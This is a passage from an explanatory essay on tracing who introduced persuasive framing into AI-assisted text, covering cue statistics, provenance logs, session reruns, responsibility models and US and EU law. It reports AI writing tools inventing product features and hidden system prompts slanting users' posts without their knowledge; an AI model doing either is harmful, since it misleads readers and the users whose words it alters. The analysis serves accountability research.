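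A person's later edits make the prompt harder to infer. When Ye and colleagues randomly replaced or swapped words in GPT-2's outputs, the estimates of the prompt became much less accurate. Real editors, however, change words deliberately. If a writer adds "dead within a year" by hand to a calm AI draft, an inverter that treats the whole text as the model's output may return a prompt asking for alarm. If the writer deletes a fear appeal they had requested, the best evidence of the request is lost.

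### How much one cue reveals

A reader can estimate whether someone asked for the framing without working out the exact prompt. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative cue when the system prompt called for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when it gave only a goal. If these rates apply and a reader initially sees a 10% chance that someone requested such cues, finding one in a reply raises that estimate to about 28%.

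Among 1,000 replies like this, 100 would follow a request, and about 30 of those would contain a cue. About 79 of the other 900 would contain one too. Someone therefore requested manipulation in about 30 of the 109 replies with a cue, or 28%:

(0.10 × 0.303) / (0.10 × 0.303 + 0.90 × 0.088) = 0.277

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines a prior probability with new evidence. The cue raises the probability of a request from 10% to about 27%, so it is still more likely that there was none. The result depends as much on the prior as on the cue. With the same cue, a prior of 1% would give 3%, and a prior of 50% would give 77%. If the reply had no cue, the probability would fall only from 10% to 8%.

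The calculation can be repeated for further cues only if the cues are independent, meaning that once we know whether there was a request, the presence of one cue doesn't change the probability of another. Under that assumption, a second cue would raise the probability to 57% and a third to 82%. But a frightening topic or an angry draft can produce several cues without any request for them. The peer reviews show a similar clustering in the origin of ideas, where a sentence that followed an AI insight had a 96% chance of being one too.

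Suppose that, among texts with one cue, a second appears in 60% of those that followed a request and 45% of the rest. The second cue would raise the probability of a request from 28% to only 34%. If the two cues always appeared together, the second would add nothing.

Finding at least one cue is also weaker evidence in a longer article. Over five independent replies, the chance of at least one cue is 84% with a request and 37% without, so finding at least one in an article of that length would raise the 10% prior to only 20%.

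### Why the rates must match the case

The rates of 30.3% and 8.8% describe one model discussing public policy in conversations. For other models or tasks, the same cue could mean something very different, as these invented rates show:

| | Cue when requested | Cue otherwise | Probability of a request, from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in the policy conversations | 30.3% | 8.8% | 28% |
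| A model that often adds the cue anyway | 35% | 25% | 13% |
| A model that almost never adds it unasked | 30% | 1% | 77% |

A reader who doesn't know which model produced the text can't choose between these rows. The reader must also count cues as the original study did, because a stricter or looser definition would change both rates.

The calculation also assumes that a model wrote the cue, but in a co-written text the person may have typed it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model wrote the relevant passage after a request for manipulation, a 60% chance that a model wrote it without one, and a 30% chance that the person wrote it. If people use the cue in 40% of such passages, finding it raises the probability of a request only from 10% to 15%, while the probability that the person wrote the passage rises from 30% to 59%.

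Even a high probability of a request wouldn't show whether it came from the user or the company.

### What a reader, journalist or regulator can say

A reader can describe the framing without knowing where it came from, for example by noting that a post predicts the high street will be dead within a year and gives no evidence. The reader can also judge whether the post is one-sided or the prediction is plausible. But the reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the AI introduced the frightening tone or the author asked for it.

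A journalist might add that a detector flagged a passage as probably AI-written, if they name the detector and give its error rates on similar text. They could also try likely prompts on a likely model and report how often similar warnings appear. That would show that the model can, and perhaps often does, produce such a warning, but not that it produced this one. In rare cases, though, a post includes a leftover line from the chat, such as "Here's a more urgent version of your post." This is strong evidence that a model was involved and was asked for urgency, but the request could still have come from a button's hidden instructions.

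A regulator can check a product page's claims against the product without attributing them to anyone. If hundreds of unrelated sellers who use the same writing tool publish the same unsupported promise, the regulator has reason to suspect a shared source. That source could be the model, the tool's system prompt or a sales page the sellers all copied, and the regulator may not be able to tell which by reading more pages. To find out, the regulator would need to test the tool or obtain records of the writing process.

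## What a record of the writing process can show

A provenance log records who or what produced each part of a text, ideally with the prompts, model versions and edits. In *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) published an early and unusually detailed set of these logs. They paid 63 people to write stories and essays with GPT-3 in an editor that offered five suggestions whenever the writer pressed the tab key. Lu and colleagues later tested their detector on these 1,445 sessions.

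The editor recorded every insertion, deletion, cursor movement and suggestion as a separate event, with its time and its source (the writer or the system). *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), which reanalysed the sessions, counts 17 pieces of information per event. A researcher can find out who wrote the final text by replaying the events in order, labelling each new character with its source, and dropping the characters the writer deletes. The remaining labels give each side's share. On average, 72.6% of the final text came from the writers.

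Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, replayed the 1,447 sessions in one version of the dataset this way. Writers kept 92.8% of the characters that came from the model and 90.4% of those they typed themselves. Programmers in a similar dataset kept only 13.7% of accepted code suggestions intact. Davalos and Zhang suggest that programmers scrutinize suggestions more because code has to run, while nothing forces a writer to return to a sentence. But the two groups differed in many other ways, and the writers had already picked each suggestion from a list of five, so keeping it doesn't show that they accepted it uncritically.

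### One sentence through a log

This invented log follows one sentence of a post about a road toll:

| Source | Recorded event | Sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Types a draft | The new toll will probably be bad for shops on the high street. |
| Writer | Sends the instruction "Improve this sentence" | No change |
| Model | Deletes "probably" and replaces "bad" with "catastrophic" | The new toll will be catastrophic for shops on the high street. |
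| Writer | Inserts "small" | The new toll will be catastrophic for small shops on the high street. |

The final sentence has 69 characters, and only the 12 in "catastrophic" came from the model. By character count, the writer wrote 83% of the sentence, but the model's one word turned a mild worry into a fear appeal. In an essay of 418 words, the average length in CoAuthor, that word would be about 0.2% of the text. Deleting "probably" turned a guess into a firm prediction, but it doesn't affect the count.

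The percentage also depends on how the tool records a rewrite. If the tool replaces the whole sentence with the model's version, 63 of the 69 characters, or 91%, will count as the model's, even though the writer had already typed most of them. CoAuthor avoided this problem because GPT-3 could only add text at the end.

A tool that rewrites sentences has to match the old words to the new ones, which it can't always do by comparing the two versions. Xiao (2026) points out in *Who Asked for This?* that correcting a word can produce the same text as deleting it and independently writing a replacement. Xiao's tool, Reactant, therefore requires the model to list which words it added, deleted or transformed, and checks this list against the two versions. A list can pass this check and still describe the edit incorrectly.

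An investigator studying framing will learn more from the events around the important words than from the totals. Here, the log shows that the writer didn't type "catastrophic" or ask for an alarming tone, but did edit the sentence after the word appeared. The log doesn't show whether the model would usually choose that word, or whether a hidden instruction encouraged it.

Ideas are harder to trace than words. Lee and colleagues looked for suggestions that introduced a new name, such as a "Dr. John" whom one writer then made part of the plot. A character count attributes every later mention of Dr. John to the writer. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions contained a new name, and writers reused 20% of those names in their own sentences. In the essays, the figures were 7% and 14%. Lee and colleagues think they underestimated the model's influence, since new ideas aren't always names.

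Asking the writer afterwards is a poor substitute for a log. Xiao cites a study in which people misremembered a week later whether ideas and text had come from AI, especially when they had mixed their own work with the model's. Feelings of authorship are also unreliable. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022), a study of 18 people, found that those who chose from a list of suggestions typed less but still felt they were the author. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), half of the 176 participants received suggestions in their own style. They took about five percentage points more of their text from the model than those who received ordinary suggestions, yet felt more ownership of it.

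### What timing alone can reveal

Davalos and Zhang also tested whether the rhythm of writing, without labels of who wrote what, shows how much a person relied on the model. They called a session collaborative if it contained at least three insertions from the model, and minimal-AI otherwise. No public dataset records people pasting in a whole AI text, so they simulated 400 such sessions. Each simulated writer pasted 90–98% of the document in one to three blocks and then made light edits.

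They trained a program to sort the sessions by features such as pauses, deletions and the size of the largest burst of text.

| Type of session | Sessions | F1 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-AI | 194 | 0.610 |
| Collaborative | 1,253 | 0.940 |
| Simulated pasting | 400 | 0.998 |

The program mistook only one real session for pasting. But its overall accuracy of 91.8% implies that it sorted about 90% of the real sessions correctly, only slightly better than the 87% it would have achieved by calling them all collaborative. Timing therefore reveals little about ordinary co-writing. The researchers acknowledge that they built the large blocks into the simulation, which makes the result for pasting less impressive. They also warn that dictation, templates and drafts from another editor look much the same as pasted AI text.

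The method has a more basic limit for framing, because the size of an insertion doesn't show how it changes the framing. Replacing "bad" with "catastrophic" is a tiny insertion, and pasting in a whole AI text creates a large burst whether the text is calm or frightening.

### What a log must contain for a rerun

An investigator who wants to know why the model wrote "catastrophic" has to run the session again with one part changed. This requires much more than labelled characters:

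| Item | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A company can update a model without changing its name |
| System prompt | It may call for framing that the user never requested |
| User prompts, with the draft at each request | The model responds to both |
| Retrieved material, such as web pages and files | An alarming news article may have supplied the alarm |
| Sampling settings | Temperature changes how often unlikely words appear |
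| Rejected suggestions | They show which ideas the writer saw and how many versions the writer chose from |
| Edits, in order | They separate the writer's wording from the model's |

A record that includes the retrieved material also lets readers check for exaggeration. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) gives an example of a literature review with such a record. The researcher writes notes on each source in a fixed format, and the model may only reorganize and summarize those notes. The published record includes the notes, the prompt and the human checks, so a reader can see whether a strong claim was already in the notes.

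Reactant's record of each request includes its exact wording, the model's name where available, and hashes of the files the model consulted. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It can confirm that a later copy is identical, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, so it helps with a rerun only if someone kept the original. Xiao's list of recorded fields does not include the sampling settings or the system prompt of the software that runs the model.

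### Rerunning the session

The investigator first restores everything as it was just before the model's edit and reruns that step unchanged many times. If no version is as alarming as the original, the reconstruction is probably missing something. Otherwise, the investigator changes one part at a time. For the toll sentence, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Change | Alarming versions per 100 |
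|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A different model | 36 |
| "Correct the spelling" instead of "Improve this sentence" | 1 |
| No system prompt | 8 |

These results would point to the company's system prompt as the source of the alarming framing, because the same model given the same request without it rarely writes alarming text. The user's instruction matters too, but the user asked only for an improvement. The difference between the two models is small enough to be due to chance.

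Longer sessions are harder to rerun because each step depends on the previous one. Suppose the writer's next instruction was "Shorten the part about small shops." If a rerun of the first step produces a sentence about traffic instead, that instruction no longer makes sense. The investigator can avoid this by rerunning each step separately from its recorded starting point, but this can't show whether earlier suggestions prompted the writer's later instructions. The log can at least show that a suggestion about shops closing appeared a minute before the writer asked for a warning. The suggestion may have prompted the request, or the writer may already have had the idea.

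Investigators can do a rerun only if they still have access to the model. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but a proprietary one is available only as long as the company offers it, and testing its successor doesn't establish how the original behaved. The company could keep retired models available to auditors, or investigators could rely on tests run while the model was in service. Without either, the log still shows that the model introduced "catastrophic", but not how often it would have done so or what would have prevented it.

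If the system prompt is secret, outsiders can't rerun the session with and without it. The company could put a hash of the system prompt in every user's log and give the prompt itself to an independent auditor. The auditor could then run that comparison and use the hash to confirm that the prompt was the one used in the session.

### What writing tools record

Commercial tools mostly record how text entered a document. Grammarly (2024) introduced Authorship, a feature that separates typed from pasted text and uses clipboard access to tell whether a passage came from, say, ChatGPT or Wikipedia. It also distinguishes changes by Grammarly's own generative AI from ordinary grammar corrections. The feature began in Google Docs, and its product page now also lists Microsoft Word and the teaching platform Canvas.

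If the writer of the toll post pasted in a sentence from ChatGPT, Authorship could identify the source but not the prompt, because it tracks typing only inside the document. A reader of the Authorship report wouldn't know whether the writer had asked ChatGPT for the word "catastrophic".

In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their writing platform of the same name with seven other products, based on the products' public documentation. All eight offer a replay of the writing process and statistics on authorship, but only Humanly, Turnitin and Grammarly record AI assistance. Humanly's AI assistant runs inside the platform, so the platform can store the exchanges with the model as well as the inserted text. The comparison doesn't cover system prompts or sampling settings. These products are mainly for checking whether students and other writers followed rules on AI use, which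 requires less information than explaining a model's choice of words.

*The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) describes a research interface that stores the writer's prompts and shows the model's influence through highlighting and a timeline. In the editor that Zhang and colleagues tested, suggestions appear in grey and turn black when the writer accepts them, so their color no longer marks them as the model's.

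Reactant links individual words to requests. One researcher used it to investigate a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student, and traced the passage to an instruction so vague that the model had also changed another file. This is one user's account, and Xiao has not formally compared the tool with others. Xiao also used Reactant to write the introduction of the paper about it. The log has 62 versions, 23 of which followed changes made outside the tool, and it has no explanation for those changes.

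### Content credentials for text

Content credentials are signed statements about a file's origin and history that can accompany the file. The main standard comes from C2PA (2026), an industry coalition. A credential can refer to part of a text, so it could in principle identify the 22nd to 33rd characters of the toll sentence as the model's. The credential also contains a hash of the content. If the writer inserts "small" after signing, the hash no longer matches, and a reader can tell that the text changed but not what it said before.

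Plain text has no obvious place for a credential. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, explain that C2PA's method turns the credential into a string of invisible characters. They object that this breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines the characters computers use. Encypher, the company that wrote C2PA's specification for text, maintains the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. According to its documentation, the invisible characters survive copying and pasting. The documentation also describes putting the credential in a labelled block in a comment or in an element in a web page's code. C2PA's guidance also allows storing credentials separately from the text.

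All of these methods deliver the credential, but its value depends on what the software puts in it. A "Made with AI" label would be true of the toll sentence but useless for attributing its framing. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) aims to describe AI's role in particular passages more precisely. It builds on PROV, a general standard that represents a history as things (such as a draft), activities (such as a rewrite) and the people or systems that carry them out. That structure suits the toll log, but someone still has to record the instruction and the rewrite.

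### Objections to logging

A log can preserve what a writer decided not to publish, such as an angry first draft or a confidential detail. Writers who expect someone to read the log may draft more cautiously or avoid asking the model frank questions. In the user study of Humanly, some of the 30 writers were uneasy about the detailed recording. Zhu and colleagues asked for opinions but did not test whether recording changed what people wrote, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

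Grammarly says that Authorship data stays encrypted on the user's device until the user creates a report. This gives the writer control over the record and protects their privacy, but it also lets a writer who asked the model for a fear appeal withhold the evidence.

Another response is to record less. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes keeping only the timing of keystrokes, rounded to make it harder to identify the typist. The method looks for longer pauses before difficult passages, which suggest that someone is composing rather than copying. Condrey warns that it may misjudge people who write in a second language, have motor impairments or use screen readers. A record of timing alone also can't show who introduced the word "catastrophic".

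To attribute framing, it would be better to record the writer's exchanges with the model than every keystroke. The log would contain what the model received, what it returned and what the writer did with the result. It would leave out sentences the writer deleted before asking for help, but it would include any private draft sent to the model, so writers should know about the recording in advance. Davalos and Zhang recommend advance notice in classrooms. They add that students should see the same timeline as their teachers, and that teachers should discuss a suspicious pattern with the student rather than treat it as conclusive.

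Logs are also incomplete when people write in more than one tool. *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports that Grammarly Authorship labelled the opening sentence of an article as from an unknown source because the author had drafted it in another editor.

That sentence accounted for all of the 3% of the article labeled "unknown." Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) adds that the same label covers text typed before tracking began and text that Google's Gemini generates inside the document. "Unknown" text can therefore be a person's own notes or a model's entire draft. C2PA's standard includes a code for marking a list of actions as incomplete, which is the honest way to handle such gaps. If a gap contains the words that create the persuasive framing, the log can't show where they came from.

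People can also falsify records. A digital signature shows only that a record has not changed since it was signed, not that it was accurate.

The most serious difficulty is that the company under scrutiny often holds the log. The company running a writing tool has the system prompt, the model version and the settings, and it decides which to record and release. Even a signed credential may be the company's own account, since C2PA attributes statements to the signer by default and the signer is usually whoever supplies the software. Giving the writer a copy of each exchange would make it harder for the company to change its account later, as would a trusted time-stamp, which C2PA's guidance describes as proof that a record existed at a certain time. Neither measure can recover a system prompt that the company never logged.

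## Who answers for the framing

Suppose a rerun of a logged session shows that a company's system prompt put "catastrophic" into the post about the road toll. That identifies a cause, but it doesn't show that the company did anything wrong or that a court could hold it liable. The writer who clicked "improve" and the engineer who set the temperature were also causes.

Blame usually also depends partly on what people knew and what they should have foreseen. A marketer who keeps "silicone" in a description has lied if they know the watch case is plastic, but has made a mistake if they believe the description. X's guideline about mainstream narratives doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have expected a pro-life lean. But a company that changes how a model explains political posts could reasonably be expected to test for one.

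Responsibility also depends on control, since a person can delete a word from their own post but not a line from a system prompt they have never seen. It depends on duty as well, because a seller is obliged to catch a false claim on their sales page and a friend who glances at the page is not.

Legal liability is separate from blame. An honest seller who publishes a false claim can be liable while deserving little blame, and slanting other people's opinions can be blameworthy even when it breaks no law.

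### A formal model of responsibility

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) models part of this question mathematically. It uses a structural causal model, which represents a process as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from its causes and random background factors. In a writing tool, the prompt and notes would determine the model's draft, and the draft and the person's edits would determine the published text. To find out what difference a decision made, one changes the rule for that decision, keeps everything else the same and recalculates.

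They define the blameworthiness of an action, compared with some alternative, as

blameworthiness = max(0, chance of the bad outcome with the action − chance with the alternative)

If a shop's pages contain a false claim 10% of the time with a writing tool and 4% of the time without it, adopting the tool has a blameworthiness of 0.06. This is p1 − p0, the numerator of the excess fraction, except that it can't fall below zero. Qi and colleagues then multiply it by a discount that depends on how much cheaper the action made the process. That step is hard to defend for advertising, because the shop keeps the savings from a tool that exposes its customers to more false claims.

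For a single bad outcome, researchers have asked whether it would also have happened if a human had made every decision. They tested this approach on chest X-rays, where a weaker program stood in for the AI and a stronger one for the doctor. The weaker program diagnosed pneumonia by itself when its confidence was high and otherwise passed the image to the stronger one.

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
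|---|---|---|
| The doctor alone would have got it right | 73 | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking for help |
| The doctor alone would have made the same error, and the AI didn't ask | 83 | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking for help |
| The doctor alone would have made the same error, and the AI asked | 2 | The doctor |

In the middle row, asking for help would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and its designers responsible, because they think a responsible AI should always consider asking. So in more than half of the 158 errors, responsibility rests on a duty to consider asking, not on whether asking would have changed the outcome.

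A writing tool could have a similar duty to mark every factual claim it adds that isn't in the notes, such as "silicone". A seller who kept a marked claim would answer for it, and the tool's designers would share responsibility for unmarked ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the doctor never sees an X-ray that the AI handles alone, while a seller can read the whole page before publishing it. It's also harder to know what the seller would have written without help. Qi and colleagues could run both programs on the same image, but if a seller wrote the same page with and without the tool, the first attempt would influence the second.

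The scheme also assigns a share of the responsibility to the AI, which can't pay a fine or compensate anyone. Someone else has to take on that share, and the mathematics doesn't determine who.

Qi and colleagues object to dividing blame by Shapley shares, which average each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could be added. They argue that these shares can put the most blame on whoever contributed most to a task. They give little support for this, and the paper they cite is about explaining models' predictions, not blame. But the invented product pages illustrate the objection. The prompt's share of the extra exaggerated claims was 8 and the model's was 7. These shares would be the same even if a trainee had typed "make it punchy" on their first day and the developer had known for a year that this phrase made the model exaggerate.

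Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, defend Shapley shares with an example in which two self-driving cars approach an icy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have stopped 80% of the time, while the second would have stopped only 40% of the time. The chance of a crash is therefore 0.2 if only the first brakes, 0.6 if only the second does, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both do. The shares are:

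first car: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Both cars did the same thing, but the first gets a larger share because it had a better chance of preventing the crash. So Shapley shares can reflect control if we calculate them from what each party could have done. They still leave out knowledge, since they don't depend on whether either car had detected the other. Mu and Najib say they aren't trying to formalize moral responsibility.

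### Four views of who should answer

The simplest view is that whoever publishes a text answers for everything in it. The publisher has the last chance to change the wording, and readers can usually identify the publisher. Making that person responsible also gives them a reason to check what the model wrote.

People may not feel responsible for text they didn't write. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner et al., 2023) studied this in two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, using postcards produced with GPT-3. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI's text, but they often did not credit the AI publicly. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, while matching the text to their own style did not change the effect. The gap between felt ownership and declared authorship was wider when they thought the ghostwriter was human.

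It seems wrong to make responsibility depend on feeling like the author, because readers rely on the name at the top, and people could reduce their responsibility by letting the model write more. But the finding by Draxler and colleagues suggests a practical weakness in holding the named person responsible, since people who don't think of a text as theirs may check it less carefully. The study looked at holiday postcards, so we don't know how far the effect extends to advertisements or political posts.

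Making the publisher responsible works better for false claims than for slant. A seller can check what a watch case is made of, but a writer can't easily detect a small slant. Suppose a tool shifts posts about gun control by an average of 0.05 on the stance scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across posts. A writer would need to compare about 70 drafts with their edited versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant, while a company with millions of posts could detect it easily. Even if each writer reviewed their own post conscientiously, the posts together would still lean to one side.

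This is a good argument for holding developers responsible for the known tendencies of their models. Developers can test a model before release and retrain it, and one correction reaches every user. However, a tendency can depend heavily on the prompt. One added sentence about accuracy removed most of the unsupported claims from Gemini's product listings, and a developer can't anticipate every prompt that lacks such a sentence. Holding developers responsible only for known tendencies also rewards those who avoid looking for them, so it would be better to include tendencies that reasonable testing would have revealed.

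The case against the platform is strongest when the framing comes from its system prompt. The platform chose the words, can test each instruction by removing it, and may be the only party that knows the instruction exists. Users can't consent to an instruction if they can't see it. The platform might object that it didn't intend the effect, but that excuse is weaker if it keeps the instruction after someone has measured the slant.

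The fourth view is that several parties share the responsibility. In the invented product pages, 8 of the 15 extra claims appeared only with a particular combination of model and prompt, so picking one culprit would be arbitrary. If a developer knowingly releases a model that invents features and a seller knowingly publishes the inventions, each can be fully to blame. Many legal systems have a comparable rule for some kinds of harm, under which the injured person can recover the whole loss from any responsible party. The parties then settle the shares among themselves, so the injured person doesn't have to work out how much each contributed.

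When several parties share responsibility for the framing, each may rely on the others to check. Sharing works best when each party has a specific job. For example, the publisher could check claims, the developer could test the model, and the platform could test its own instructions.

### Advertising law and the person who publishes

For commercial text, US law comes close to the first view. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material. A point is material if it affects what consumers do about a product, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out that the FTC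 doesn't have to prove that any particular consumer was deceived.

The advertiser's intent and tools aren't part of this test. If a listing promises data the product doesn't return, buyers get the wrong impression whether the seller lied, trusted a model or misread the manual. A seller therefore can't defend a false claim by showing that the model added it.

Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they publish them. If a model adds "silicone" to a case's description and the seller publishes it without checking, the seller may have broken the law. This is so even if the case is silicone, because the seller had no basis for the claim at the time.

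These rules usually don't cover vague praise. In US law such praise is called puffery, on the assumption that reasonable buyers don't take it literally. "Revolutionize education for every student" would probably count as puffery in a software ad, while "raises test scores by 20%" would need evidence. Much of the kind of enthusiasm that models add is therefore legal, whether the model or the user added it.

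Knowledge can still affect the penalty. The FTC generally has to show, to obtain civil penalties when a company breaks one of its rules, that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive and prohibited. A log showing that the tool had marked a claim as unsupported before the seller published it would be damaging evidence.

### Rytr and the supplier of the tool

The FTC's case against Rytr concerned whether the company behind a writing tool can also be liable. Rytr sells an AI writing service that included a function for generating customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC published a complaint alleging that these reviews contained specific details users had never supplied, and that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled and accepted an order banning it from offering a review-writing service.

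That order is no longer in effect. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the FTC had set it aside. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the original order, was by then the FTC's chairman. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency concluded that the complaint had never described a violation. It listed three situations in which a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

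- It supplies sellers with deceptive marketing material.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

According to the FTC, Rytr fitted none of them. The complaint didn't allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing material, or even that anyone had published a false review. The tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. Large numbers of reviews did not show that Rytr knew how people were using them.

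The first of these conclusions depends on whether the customer or the tool supplied the false claim. The FTC treated any false review as something a customer might make with Rytr's tool. But if a user enters only the name of a vacuum cleaner and receives a review praising its battery life, the claim about the battery didn't come from the user. An investigator could test this by giving the tool only product names and counting the details it adds. The order quotes Ferguson's earlier objection that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, paper and word processors. That comparison works for a tool that records what people want to say, but not for one that adds claims they didn't supply.

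Such a test wouldn't have saved the case, because the complaint also lacked evidence that anyone published the reviews. But it could help a stronger complaint meet the knowledge requirement. A developer has more reason than a pencil maker to expect deception if its own tests show that its model regularly invents product features and it knows that customers publish the model's listings without checking them.

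### When a company steers the output

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) would make some hidden instructions a legal problem. It concerns companies that steer their models away from what users ask for or reasonably expect. According to the FTC, a company that distorts outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons could be deceiving its customers.

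Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the proposal covers deliberate steering for any motive, including complying with a state law. Inaccurate outputs alone would not be a violation. A clear and conspicuous disclosure could prevent liability, but a general disclaimer probably would not.

Attribution would matter much more under this policy than under ordinary advertising law. If a writing tool slants posts because of a line in its system prompt, the company may have steered it deliberately. If the same slant appears without the line, it may be a tendency that the company failed to notice. Even the first finding doesn't prove intent, because a company can write an instruction without intending its effect. X, for example, might say that it wanted Grok to be skeptical, not pro-life.

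The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the FTC as still processing the responses. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would describe how the FTC interprets existing law, and courts could disagree.

Some of the objections are constitutional. Keith Fentonmiller argues in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects. He points out that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because judging the slogan would have meant judging the news. He adds that Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic worldview and also promises the truth, could face charges for doing what its users want. Public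 Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) also object on First Amendment grounds.

This argument is more convincing for a chatbot or a news channel than for a tool that edits people's posts. Viewers know that Fox News chose its stories. When a hidden instruction slants someone's post about abortion, readers assume the result is that person's opinion, and the person may assume so too. A right to express one's own views doesn't obviously include a right to change someone else's without telling them.

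In the United States, Section 230 may also protect a platform from a lawsuit. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, but it doesn't cover content that the service helped to create or develop, even in part. A court may therefore have to decide who contributed the unlawful part of a co-written text.

The best-known precedent is a 2008 appeals court decision about Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site. The site required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and the court held that Section 230 did not protect it from claims that those questions led to housing discrimination. Section 230 did protect it from claims over what users typed in an open comment box. A button with a fixed hidden instruction is more like the required questions than the comment box.

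The court also said that a site keeps its protection if it corrects a user's spelling, but loses it if it removes the word "not" from a statement that someone did not steal an artwork, because that edit creates the libel. By the same reasoning, a company whose model adds a false accusation to a user's post would probably lose its protection for that accusation, while a company whose model only fixes the commas would keep it. The central evidence would be a log of the edit, which would show whether the accusation was already in the writer's draft.

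Platforms may also find it hard to use both defences at once, because a platform that claims a slant as its own protected speech can't easily argue that the user alone provided it. Another appeals court used similar reasoning in 2024, when it held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression. But losing Section 230's protection doesn't make a company liable unless the text breaks a law, and a slanted opinion usually doesn't.

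### Political text in the European Union

Tsirtsis and colleagues examine the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) and conclude that the slant they measured is legal in the EU. They call this a severe gap in accountability.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. It is unclear whether they must test if a model nudges the opinions in a text it edits. Developers of models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train must also assess and reduce any systemic risk, but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that slanted edits are serious enough to count as one.

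The EU AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. A button for improving posts isn't intended for that, even if it has that effect. US advertising law is nearly the reverse, because the effect on a reasonable consumer matters and the intention usually doesn't. Under the Act, an internal memo about a feature's purpose might therefore matter more than a careful measurement of its slant.

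The paper describes the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. They bind both the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*.

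Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text that informs the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that they used it. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* says the duty covers text that AI has only edited. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists politics, public health and consumer safety among matters of public interest, so an article about a road toll would almost certainly qualify.

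As an exception, nobody has to disclose the use of AI if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Guidelines dated 20 July (European Commission, 2026) devote a section to this exception. According to Stephenson Harwood, a cursory check isn't enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after final approval.

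If an editor carefully reviews an AI-drafted article about the toll, approves it and publishes it, no label is necessary, even if the model wrote every alarming sentence. If the editor instead clicks "improve" after approving the article and publishes the result unread, the exception no longer applies. A log would help to settle whether the exception applies, mainly by showing the order of events, because the exception doesn't depend on who introduced the alarm.

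The exemption for purely personal activity may be narrower than private users expect. In an example from William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, someone who shares a deepfake of a local politician on social media to criticize the politician's decisions isn't exempt, because the deepfake could influence public debate. The same argument might apply to a resident who uses AI to write posts against the toll.

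The company that provides a writing tool has a separate duty to mark generated text in a way that software can detect. This duty doesn't apply to standard editing or to edits that don't substantially change the meaning. Experiments that compare drafts with edited versions help show whether the second exception applies. If a tool reverses the stance of many posts, its provider can hardly claim that the edits don't substantially change the meaning, but could still argue that they are standard editing.

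Neither the label nor the mark would tell readers that a text had become more extreme or more favourable to one side.

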